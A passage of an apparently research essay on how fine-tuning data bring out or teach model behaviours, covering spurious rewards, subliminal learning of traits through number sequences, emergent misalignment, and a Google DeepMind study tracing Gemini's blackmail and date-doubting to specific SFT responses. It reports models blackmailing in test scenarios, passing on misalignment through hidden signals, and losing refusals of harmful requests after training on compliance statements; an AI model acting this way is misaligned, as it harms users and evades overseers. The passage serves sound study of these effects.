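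It may seem odd that coin tosses strengthen anything. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Under random rewards, the expected advantage of every answer is zero, so upward and downward pushes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. If $\rho$ is the new probability divided by the old one, the algorithm maximises

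$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up, but a negative one still pushes it down. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 1% meets this asymmetry as soon as it passes 1.2%. A token that started at 90% never does, because it would have to pass 108%. If it falls below 72%, the opposite asymmetry applies and training can only push it back up. Clipping therefore tends to preserve what the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared and results varied by chance from run to run.

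Code isn't the whole explanation. Rewarding wrong answers only when they contained no Python raised the MATH-500 score just as much as before. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a page by the same team, describes a meaningless prompt that gave the model a 19.4% improvement over its default prompt without any training.

A rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and often gave the correct answer as well. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed no problems word for word. Wu and colleagues then trained it on freshly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards brought steady gains. They also found that much of the apparent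 improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, since the untrained model scored considerably better without it.

Long arithmetic differs from the problems in MATH-500, so a useful habit might not help with it even if no answers had leaked. But Shao and colleagues' own results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition written after the models' training, also suggest that leaked answers played a part. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence by tracing the retrieval of memorised solutions to the model's middle layers.

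In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still explain the gains by clipping, but say that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It lists a third explanation, that strong models of any family can benefit and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. The disagreement matters less for the question of substitutes, because the model acquired what the rewards bring out, whether a way of reasoning or memorised answers, before this training began.

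The prompts may also contribute to the behaviour. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train models on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether "Solve the math problem" came before the string. An instruction can bring out mathematical behaviour that random updates then happen to reinforce, even when there is no problem to solve.

### Owls in the numbers

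In all of these cases, most of the behaviour comes from the starting model. Subliminal learning works differently. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and with code or mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

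Neither manual inspection nor language-model classifiers reliably found the trait in the data, so a judge that ranks documents by content would have no basis for its ranking. The transfer usually failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to one model rather than a coded reference to owls that any reader could learn to spot.

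Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the starting point matters. A simplified version, for a student that copies the teacher's numerical outputs, goes as follows. Let both models start with parameters $\theta_0$, and let a small change $\delta$ give the teacher its trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

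$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher in parameter space, whatever the input is about. If $\delta$ came from a training step that made the teacher express a stronger preference for owls, the student's step strengthens the same preference in the student, or at worst has no effect on it, to a first approximation. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, $J\delta$ no longer describes the difference between their outputs, so the argument fails.

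The theorem doesn't fully cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher had the same weights as the student plus a prompt, and the student learned from sampled text over many steps. Nature Asia's summary of the published paper notes that the mechanism is still unclear and that the traits were simple. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, although the theorem doesn't depend on them.

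Filtering data by content fails to prevent both subliminal learning and persona selection, for different reasons. In persona selection, the data needn't contain the broader behaviour because the model supplies it. In subliminal learning, the data do contain a signal for the trait, in a form that people and classifiers can't read. In control experiments, students trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt didn't develop a preference for owls, so number sequences as such don't bring out a latent preference. Changing the teacher's favourite animal also changed the student's.

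That is why it makes sense to call this hidden teaching, although the owl example fits the term only loosely. The student could already have professed a love of owls if prompted to, as the teacher was. A small classifier of handwritten digits is a clearer example. Cloud and colleagues trained a student to match a teacher's outputs on inputs that weren't digits, using only outputs that didn't represent any digit. The student learned to classify digits, which it couldn't do before.

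Subliminal learning requires a shared starting point, and the models that wrote most of OLMo 3's fine-tuning responses don't share its starting weights. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain why programming problems changed OLMo 3's political answers.

### Which data make good substitutes?

Some datasets cannot substitute for others. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's domain (its topic) from its task (the kind of response requested). They wrote harmful responses for every combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They then fine-tuned models on one combination at a time and tested each model on all twelve.

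Misalignment spread easily between domains and less easily between tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring was likely to tutor harmfully in finance as well, but less likely to write harmful summaries. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. The easy spread between domains fits Wang and colleagues' finding that bad advice from any domain had a similar effect, since the task was always advice. It also suggests that deleting every document on one topic is a poor way to remove a behaviour, because documents on other topics can teach the same behaviour through the same task, though Askin and colleagues didn't run such deletions.

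The test prompt also matters. Prompts that left more room for a coherent harmful answer tended to get more misaligned answers. An open question about a risky investment, for example, leaves more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* uses a related measure that doesn't rely on human categories, the overlap between the activations of training and test prompts before fine-tuning. This overlap helped explain where misalignment appeared.

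To study what the starting model contributes, Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on artificial sequences in which each task had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" type of answer. Misaligned answers spread more widely after fine-tuning on tasks the model had learned well, though this comparison involved only six tasks. In another experiment, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other domains for the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%, but made little difference for the easiest task. Because the two types of answer are arbitrary patterns, the results show how training can spread a pattern but don't show anything about harmful personas.

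One study of subliminal learning separated the teacher from the data by having a student match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on text that another model had written. The tasks on which the student became misaligned depended mainly on the teacher. In one experiment, the teacher was trained on harmful medical tutoring and the text came from a model trained on harmful sports summaries, and 61.5% of the student's medical tutoring answers were misaligned. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the text, 5.0% of those answers were misaligned.

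In ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, responses to unrelated maths problems passed on less misalignment than responses to varied prompts, even when there were many more of them. Students trained on 1,200 responses a round to varied prompts were misaligned 57.6% of the time on average, compared with 25.6% for students trained on 7,500 responses a round to maths problems. The starting model's rate was 6.7%. Some of the gap may come from mildly harmful answers to the varied prompts that slipped past the filter, which is less likely to happen with maths.

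### Three kinds of substitute

If a model still shows a behaviour after being retrained without some of its fine-tuning data, the remaining data may contain other examples that teach the same thing, different examples that lead the model to adopt the same persona, or a hidden signal. Each possibility requires a different way of searching the data.

| | Repeated lesson | Shared persona | Hidden signal |
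|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Fifty documents stating one fact | Bad car advice and insecure code | Numbers from an owl-loving teacher |
| What the examples have in common | Their content | The kind of speaker who would write them | The model that wrote them |
| Can a search by content find them? | Usually | Only the ones that resemble the behaviour | No |
| Do they work on a different base model? | Yes | Often, if it has a similar persona | Usually not |
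| What a deletion has to cover | Every version of the lesson | Every kind of data that selects the persona | Everything the teacher wrote |

Training a different base model on the same data is especially useful for telling a persona from a hidden signal. Synthetic pairs that Vetter and colleagues made from pages that activated a Gemma 3 latent misaligned Gemma 2, and the reverse also worked. Paulo and colleagues' bad advice misaligned OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. Cloud and colleagues' numbers, by contrast, passed a trait from GPT-4.1 nano to another copy of itself but not to Qwen2.5. Successful transfer between unrelated models makes a hidden signal unlikely, but a failed transfer is harder to interpret because the second model may lack the persona.

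The cases can also overlap. A student model trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning about maths problems became misaligned on unrelated questions. The signal was hidden, but it may have worked by strengthening a harmful persona the student already had.

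## What does replacing responses show that deleting them does not?

Deleting a training example removes both its prompt and its response. Response replacement keeps the prompt but trains the model on a different response. Deletion therefore only removes evidence for a behaviour, while replacement can also add evidence against it. Replacement has changed several behaviours that survived deletion, but the added evidence makes it harder to tell how much the original responses contributed.

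### Why replacement has a larger effect

In the earlier model of a contest between examples, the log-odds of the behaviour are $a\,(m-k)$, where $m$ and $k$ are the numbers of examples for and against it and $a$ is the strength of each example. Deleting $d$ supporting examples lowers $m-k$ by $d$, but replacing their responses with opposing ones lowers it by $2d$, because $k$ rises as $m$ falls. Suppose $a=0.01$ and the data contain 1,000 supporting examples and no opposing ones, so that over 99.99% of answers show the behaviour. Deleting 600 examples lowers the rate to 98%, while replacing their responses lowers it to 12%. Swapping the labels of preference pairs, as Goodfire did, works in a similar way.

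A real replacement can push more than twice as hard as a deletion. For a prompt $x$, an original response $y$ and a new response $y'$, influence functions estimate the two changes in the behaviour score as

$$\Delta_{\text{delete}} \approx -\frac{I(x,y)}{N}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{replace}} \approx \frac{I(x,y') - I(x,y)}{N}$$

By the end of training, the model usually predicts the original response $y$ well, so $y$ has a small gradient and a small influence score. The model gives an unfamiliar replacement $y'$ a lower probability, so $y'$ tends to have a larger gradient. Most of the estimated change from replacing $y$ can therefore come from $y'$.

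It also matters that replacing a response keeps the prompt. Suppose a shop's chatbot is rude about refunds, and the developers delete every training conversation about refunds. With no refund examples to follow, the chatbot handles refunds the way it handles everything else, so it may still be rude if its other training conversations are slightly curt. Training it on polite replies to the same refund requests would teach it directly how to respond.

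### Seven explanations for failed filtering

In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers replaced responses in SFT data to investigate why filtering that data so often fails. They looked at SFT because Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the released models on safety tests, as reported in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. This may not hold for other companies' models.

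The researchers considered seven explanations for why a behaviour might survive filtering:

| Explanation | Why filtering would fail |
|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Examples too mild for the filter to catch still teach the behaviour |
| Subliminal learning | The responses carry a hidden signal from a teacher with the same initial weights |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and the model adopts traits it associated with Gemini in pretraining |
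| Persona from post-training | The remaining SFT data still suggest an assistant that has the behaviour |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts don't settle what to do in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts, such as trick questions, skew the model even if the responses are perfect |
| Pretraining lock-in | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the behaviour |

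To narrow down the possible explanations, the researchers compared two fine-tuning pipelines with different base models, prompts and responses. Gemini 3 Flash showed the behaviours of interest after SFT, and OLMo 3 did not. The researchers then trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on OLMo's prompts with responses from different models. If a behaviour remained even with OLMo's responses, the likely explanation would be pretraining lock-in or underspecification. If it remained only with a Gemini model's responses, those responses must be the cause.

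Replacement suited this design because the researchers could change any share of the responses without shrinking the dataset. If they had deleted most of the data instead, the model might have overfit to the few examples left.

### Two traits followed the teacher

The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and made four versions of the dataset. One kept the original responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three each used responses from a different model: Gemini 3.1 Pro or one of two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

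They then measured three traits. They counted how often the model blackmailed someone in a contrived scenario that gave it the opportunity. To measure doubt about the date, they gave the model 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it questioned whether it was really 2026. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had a judge rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

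The model still blackmailed and doubted the date when it trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on the original OLMo responses. Results with Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern, so the original responses weren't a special case. A student's scores generally rose and fell with its teacher's, but students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

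Negative emotion depended on the prompts instead. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's SFT data to OLMo's prompts, and with those prompts it depended little on which model had written the responses. Something specific to Gemini's prompts, or to the responses to them, may have caused it. Pretraining also seems to matter, since OLMo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after both were trained on the same OLMo data.

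The comparison between pipelines is harder to interpret for blackmail. OLMo almost never noticed in its reasoning that blackmail was an option, so it may have refrained only because it wasn't capable enough. The four students are easier to compare because they share a base model. The one trained on OLMo's original responses noticed the option slightly less often than the others, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail.

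Gemini may not be the only model that doubts the date. In a quick check, a reader of Google DeepMind's study found that two of Google's open Gemma models doubted it too, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

### Swapping the teacher for a few hundred prompts

Next, the researchers changed the teacher for only some of the prompts. A language-model judge flagged 734 prompts where the Gemini or OLMo response mentioned a date, and 540 where either response involved roleplay. The researchers mixed Gemini and OLMo responses or dropped the flagged prompts. The date prompts controlled the trained model's doubt about the date, and the roleplay prompts controlled blackmail.

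| Responses to flagged prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the trait appear? | Rate in a toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes | 99.99% |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini | Yes | 95% |
| OLMo | Gemini | No | 5% |
| Gemini | OLMo | Yes | 95% |
| None (prompts dropped) | OLMo | No | 5% |
| OLMo | OLMo | No | 0.01% |

The third column simplifies results that varied by degree. The last column comes from a version of the contest model in which the flagged prompts together add 6 to the log-odds with Gemini's responses, subtract 6 with OLMo's, and contribute nothing if dropped. All the other prompts together add or subtract 3. For the date set, each flagged prompt therefore counts about 25 times as much as any other. That is plausible, because a response about dates is more relevant to a test about dates than a response about algebra is.

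The toy model shows that the results are consistent with each other, but it wrongly predicts a sudden jump when about half of the responses come from Gemini. Doubt about the date rose smoothly as the researchers replaced more randomly chosen responses with Gemini's, while blackmail rose less steadily and took fewer Gemini responses to increase.

Replacing the responses in the flagged sets with OLMo's stops the traits, but deleting the prompts does not. Google DeepMind describes the sets as both sufficient and necessary for the traits, but they are necessary only by the standard of a replacement test, not a leave-out test.

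The deletion runs make it possible to split the effect of a replacement in two:

$$B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}} = (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{dropped}}) + (B_{\text{dropped}} - B_{\text{new}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing the old responses, and the second is the effect of adding the new ones. When the other prompts have Gemini's responses, replacing Gemini's responses to the flagged prompts with OLMo's lowers the toy model's rate by 95 percentage points. Removing Gemini's responses accounts for 5 of those points, and adding OLMo's accounts for the other 90. In this setting, OLMo's responses suppress a trait that the rest of the data would otherwise produce.

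When the other prompts have OLMo's responses, the trait is absent if the flagged prompts are missing and appears if they are present with Gemini's responses. This is close to the check for redundant causes based on the NESS test, with Gemini's other responses as the suspected substitutes. Gemini's responses about dates can therefore produce the doubt, even though they weren't needed for it when the rest of the data also came from Gemini.

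The researchers also tried three other sets: 210 prompts on which either model refused, the 89 of those that came from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, and 2,327 on which either response mentioned that it might be in a simulation. None of these affected doubt about the date more than their size would suggest. But almost all affected blackmail, especially when the researchers added a little Gemini data to a dataset of OLMo responses. Even the 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

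That makes the explanation for blackmail less certain. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that a student model that learns to roleplay also learns to blackmail. Roleplay may well contribute, but it doesn't obviously explain why responses to prompts about safety had a similar effect.

### Which explanations remain

For blackmail and doubt about the date, these results count strongly against pretraining lock-in, because the same base model lost both traits when trained on other responses. They also count against underspecification and bad prompts as the main explanation, because all four versions used the same prompts. For negative emotion, both explanations remain possible.

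Subliminal learning is unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. A simple version of the pretraining-persona explanation also looks doubtful, because if SFT had activated a single Gemini persona, all three traits should have appeared and disappeared together.

That leaves simple generalisation and a persona from post-training as possible explanations for why the traits survived deletion, and Google DeepMind couldn't tell which is right. The traits rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the data, which the researchers regard as mild evidence for a persona. But traces of doubt scattered across Gemini's responses could also add up to a smooth rise.

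The difference matters to a developer who wants to remove the trait. If mild examples are responsible, a stricter filter should eventually work. If the rest of the data suggest a persona with the trait, even a perfect filter for the trait could fail. The study shows which prompts matter, but it can't settle this question. It swaps whole responses, and the two teachers also differ in style, length, reasoning and knowledge, so it can't isolate which features of the responses matter.

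### Rewriting influential examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, compares deletion and replacement more directly because it applies both to the same examples. The paper used influence functions to rank 64,000 examples by how strongly they encouraged or discouraged abstention. Deleting or upweighting the 1,600 examples at either end of the ranking had weak and inconsistent effects in the four models.

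Replacing the responses worked much better than deleting them. The researchers wrote 80 general statements declining to answer and used them as the new responses. The table below shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random responses replaced | Abstention-encouraging examples replaced | Abstention-discouraging examples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
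| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing responses with ones that encouraged answering made the models abstain less. The effects of replacement generally grew as the number of selected examples increased from 800 to 3,200, whereas the effects of deletion followed no clear pattern.

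Adding abstaining responses worked well at both ends of the ranking. One example from the end that encouraged abstention asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines to give one. One from the end that discouraged it asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway. The original responses differ in whether they abstain, but both prompts are well suited to teaching a model when to do so.

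The ranking therefore seems to be good at finding relevant prompts, whatever the original responses did. Consistent with this, ranking examples by the size of their influence and ignoring its direction also worked well. Luo and colleagues also tried a probe for unanswerable questions, but adding abstaining responses to the examples it ranked highest had little effect, probably because many already had such responses.

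The gains were largest for the kinds of unanswerable question that the researchers had used to compute the ranking, so the new responses didn't just make the models refuse everything. But the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on which end of the ranking they replaced.

### When random replacements do nearly as well

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B's refusals of harmful requests. To weaken refusal, they replaced responses with one of 20 statements such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." Higher scores in the table mean safer behaviour.

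| Benchmark | Original data | Refusal-encouraging examples deleted | Random responses replaced | Refusal-encouraging examples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.520 | 0.567 |
| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.573 | 0.445 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.677 | 0.514 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.416 |

On WildJailbreak, replacing the refusal-encouraging examples lowered the score by 0.458, while replacing random examples lowered it by 0.446. The selection advantage was therefore only 0.012, and almost all of the effect came from what the model learned from the new responses. Without the random control, the 0.458 drop would have looked like strong evidence that influence functions had found the source of refusal.

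The choice of examples mattered more on other benchmarks. Averaged over all five benchmarks, replacing random examples had about 73% of the effect of replacing the refusal-encouraging ones. Replacing the refusal-discouraging examples had the same average effect as replacing random ones.

The choice of examples mattered more when the goal was to strengthen refusal. Replacing responses with refusals in random examples barely changed the average of the five scores, while doing so in the refusal-encouraging examples raised it by 0.04. But the latter also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

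One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that a promise to comply fits almost any prompt, so the model can learn it from one kind of request and repeat it on others. A refusal attached to a random request for a recipe doesn't teach the model which requests are dangerous. The fall may also overstate the harm, because a model that answers a harmful request with only "I am fully ready to comply" hasn't refused but also hasn't provided any help.

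### Control is weaker evidence than cause

A successful replacement shows that the new responses can control a behaviour, but not that the old responses caused it. Similarly, aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

In the refusal experiment, for example, replacing the responses in 1,600 randomly chosen SFT examples greatly weakened refusal, though most of those examples presumably had little to do with refusing harmful requests. The weakening therefore does not imply that the original responses had taught the model to refuse.

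New data can also affect behaviours that seem unrelated to it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built thousands of small, ordinary-looking datasets, some by rewriting the responses in existing data. These datasets brought out unrelated behaviours, often in several families of models. If so many datasets can change a behaviour, finding one that does is weak evidence of how the original model acquired it.

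Comparing against a matched random replacement can show whether the choice of examples matters. But even if replacing the selected responses changes the behaviour much more than replacing random ones, that would not establish that the old responses caused it, because the selected prompts could just be good places to teach the opposite. To learn about the old responses, an experimenter also needs a run without those examples or a run that adds the old responses to data that don't otherwise produce the behaviour, and Google DeepMind did both.

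Replacing responses can also fail to remove the behaviour, as apparently happened when Rosser and Lee removed the marks for bold text from their training data. Such a failure would be stronger evidence that something outside the changed responses maintains the behaviour than a failed deletion would be, but Rosser and Lee's result is disputed.

### The comparison with activation patching

Google DeepMind compares its method with activation patching, a technique for finding which parts of a model matter for a particular output. Researchers run the model on one prompt and replace some of its internal activations with those from another prompt. For example, they might run "The Colosseum is in" with some activations from "The Louvre is in". If the model's answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. An older alternative, ablation, sets the activations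 to zero.

In this analogy, the two fine-tuning pipelines are the two prompts, the responses are the activations, and the test scores after training are the output. Replacing responses corresponds to patching, and deleting examples corresponds to ablation.

The analogy works well for redundancy. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies an idealised model whose output is a sum of contributions from separate components. If component $i$ contributes $c_i(A)$ on input $A$ and $c_i(B)$ on input $B$, then the two interventions change the output on $B$ by

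$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = c_i(A) - c_i(B), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ablate}} = -c_i(B)$$

Suppose a model has two components, each contributing 2 on input $A$ and −1 on input $B$, and answers "yes" if their total is positive. On input $B$ the total is −2, so the model answers "no". Ablating either component sets its contribution to 0, which raises the total to −1 and leaves the answer unchanged. Patching in either component's value from input $A$ raises the total to 1, which flips the answer. An experimenter who only ablates would conclude that neither component matters, while one who only patches might conclude that each controls the answer by itself. Khemais describes this as ablation understating a component's importance and patching overstating it. Deleting responses can likewise understate their importance, and replacing them can overstate it.

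Both kinds of replacement also reveal only differences between the original and its replacement. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can locate the parts of a model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not the parts that handle political leaders in general. Likewise, if Gemini's and OLMo's responses both encourage bold text, swapping one for the other won't show that either does.

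The analogy is weaker in other respects. Patching leaves the model's weights unchanged, while replacing responses requires training a new model, in which every remaining example may have a different effect. Patching experiments often use prompts that differ in only one detail, but two teachers' responses to the same prompt can differ in almost everything. One reason to prefer patching over setting activations to zero is that zeroing can put a model in a state it would never normally reach. This reason applies less to preferring replacement over deletion, because a dataset with a few hundred fewer examples is still an ordinary dataset.

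Researchers who use activation patching also have to distinguish what can control a behavior from what normally causes it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching a chosen direction in a model's activations can change its output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. How often this happens in practice is disputed, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). In fine-tuning, the promises to comply may have worked similarly, by teaching the model a new habit that overrode its refusals without changing whatever had produced them.

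A component's measured importance can also depend on the state of other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that, for this reason, patching one component at a time can hide or exaggerate its importance. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) recommends patching two components together as well as separately, which makes interactions between them much easier to detect.

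Google DeepMind's experiment includes the equivalent of this design, with a run for each of the four combinations of teacher for the flagged prompts and teacher for the rest. The rest of Gemini's responses are enough to produce the trait by themselves, but only the runs without the flagged prompts show this. In the four combination runs, the trait appears whenever Gemini wrote the responses to the flagged prompts and never when OLMo's teachers did, so those runs alone would wrongly suggest that the rest of the data are irrelevant.

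## How can elicitation be measured without deleting data?

Deleting or replacing training examples can show which data a behaviour depends on, but it doesn't directly show whether the model already had the behaviour before fine-tuning. To investigate that, researchers can measure how much information fine-tuning had to add before the behaviour appeared, or sample the starting model many times to see whether it ever produces the behaviour.

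### Counting the bits that fine-tuning adds

Reminding someone of a fact usually takes fewer words than teaching it. Excess description length (EDL), which Donoway and colleagues introduced in January 2026, applies this idea to fine-tuning. It measures how much useful information a model takes from its training labels, the answers it learns to give.

The model predicts each label before training on it. If it gives the correct label probability $p$, encoding the label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with 25% takes 2 bits, and one with 99% takes about 0.015 bits.

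These quantities are the lengths of possible messages. Imagine that Alice has the whole dataset, Bob has only the prompts, and both have the same starting model and training recipe. Alice sends Bob the labels one at a time, using a code that gives shorter codewords to labels the model gives higher probability. After each label, both train their copies on it in the same way. Bob ends up with exactly Alice's fine-tuned model without receiving any of its billions of parameters. Her messages contained everything that changed the model, apart from the prompts and the training recipe.

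Some of those bits may be noise that no model could learn to predict. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the final model would still have to pay for the same number of new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i,y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the model's loss on label $y_i$ for prompt $x_i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss per example on held-out data from the same distribution. If training makes several passes over the data, the sum includes only the first pass, but later passes still affect $\theta^*$.

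The subtracted code length needs to come from held-out examples, because memorising the training labels would otherwise inflate EDL. Suppose the labels are 1,000 coin tosses and the model memorises them. Encoding them takes about 1,000 bits at first and almost none afterwards, so subtracting their final code length would leave an excess of nearly 1,000 bits. But each new toss still takes at least 1 bit to encode, so EDL is about zero, as it should be for a model that has learned nothing useful for new examples. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. A clearly negative value is a sign of overfitting.

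### Fifteen bits or fifteen hundred

Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 2 bits per example to 0.5 over 20 examples, and its held-out loss also ends at 0.5. Encoding the labels during training takes 1.25 bits per example on average, which is 0.75 more than under the final model, so EDL is about 15 bits. If the same fall takes 2,000 examples, EDL is about 1,500 bits. Both models improve equally, so we can't tell them apart by comparing scores before and after training. But the second model needed a hundred times as much information, which suggests teaching, while the first model's 15 bits suggests elicitation.

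No fixed number of bits separates the two. Donoway and colleagues look at how EDL changes with the size of the dataset, which the same two invented learners can illustrate if their losses stay at 0.5 once they reach it:

| Training examples | Fast learner: total EDL | Fast learner: EDL per example | Slow learner: total EDL | Slow learner: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.0075 |
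| 200 | 15 | 0.075 | 15 | 0.075 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 0.0075 | 1,500 | 0.75 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 0.00075 | 1,500 | 0.075 |

With 200 examples, both learners have absorbed 15 bits, but the fast one has finished learning while the slow one's loss has fallen only to 1.85. The number of bits therefore means little without a measure of how much the learner improved.

EDL per example falls throughout for the fast learner, but rises and then falls for the slow one. Donoway and colleagues treat the first pattern as a signature of elicitation and the second as a signature of teaching. However, the fast learner's EDL per example would also rise during its first 20 examples, so an experimenter who measured only very small datasets could mistake elicitation for teaching.

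One of their toy models helps explain the rise. A task depends on $K$ separate facts, each training example states one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. After $n$ examples, the expected EDL is about

$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 facts worth 3 bits each, EDL per example peaks at about 0.9 bits after roughly 180 examples, and total EDL levels off at 300 bits. Early in training, the model has a high loss on each new fact but still can't predict most test answers. Once it knows nearly all the facts, further examples mostly repeat them.

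Elicitation can be much quicker because training only has to select which of the model's abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which a model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". The model can produce all three, and a single example may be enough to show which kind of reply is wanted. If the three seemed equally likely, that example would take only about 1.6 bits to encode.

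### How little training is enough?

Freezing most of a model's parameters also limits how much information it can absorb during fine-tuning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes fine-tuning only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 400 bytes. A logistic curve fit the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. This pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

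*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses EDL, reports that a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to reach comparable performance took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

Donoway and colleagues also preview experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, but at more than 1 bit for teaching. They have no theory that predicts these thresholds. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* that an adapter's storage per parameter depends more on where its parameters are in the model than on how many it has. A threshold measured with one adapter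 design may therefore not apply to another.

Another approach is to train without the correct labels. If a model learns as much from its own guesses as from the right answers, the right answers can't have taught it much. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tests a method that feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples and makes them logically consistent. With about 2,000 examples, fine-tuning with this method recovered 91–99% of the improvement that correct labels gave. With about 30,000 examples, the method fell further behind. The researchers' explanation is that larger runs probably teach the model something new. So training on the same task can mainly elicit what the model already knows at first and teach it more later.

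### Reweighting what the model can already reach

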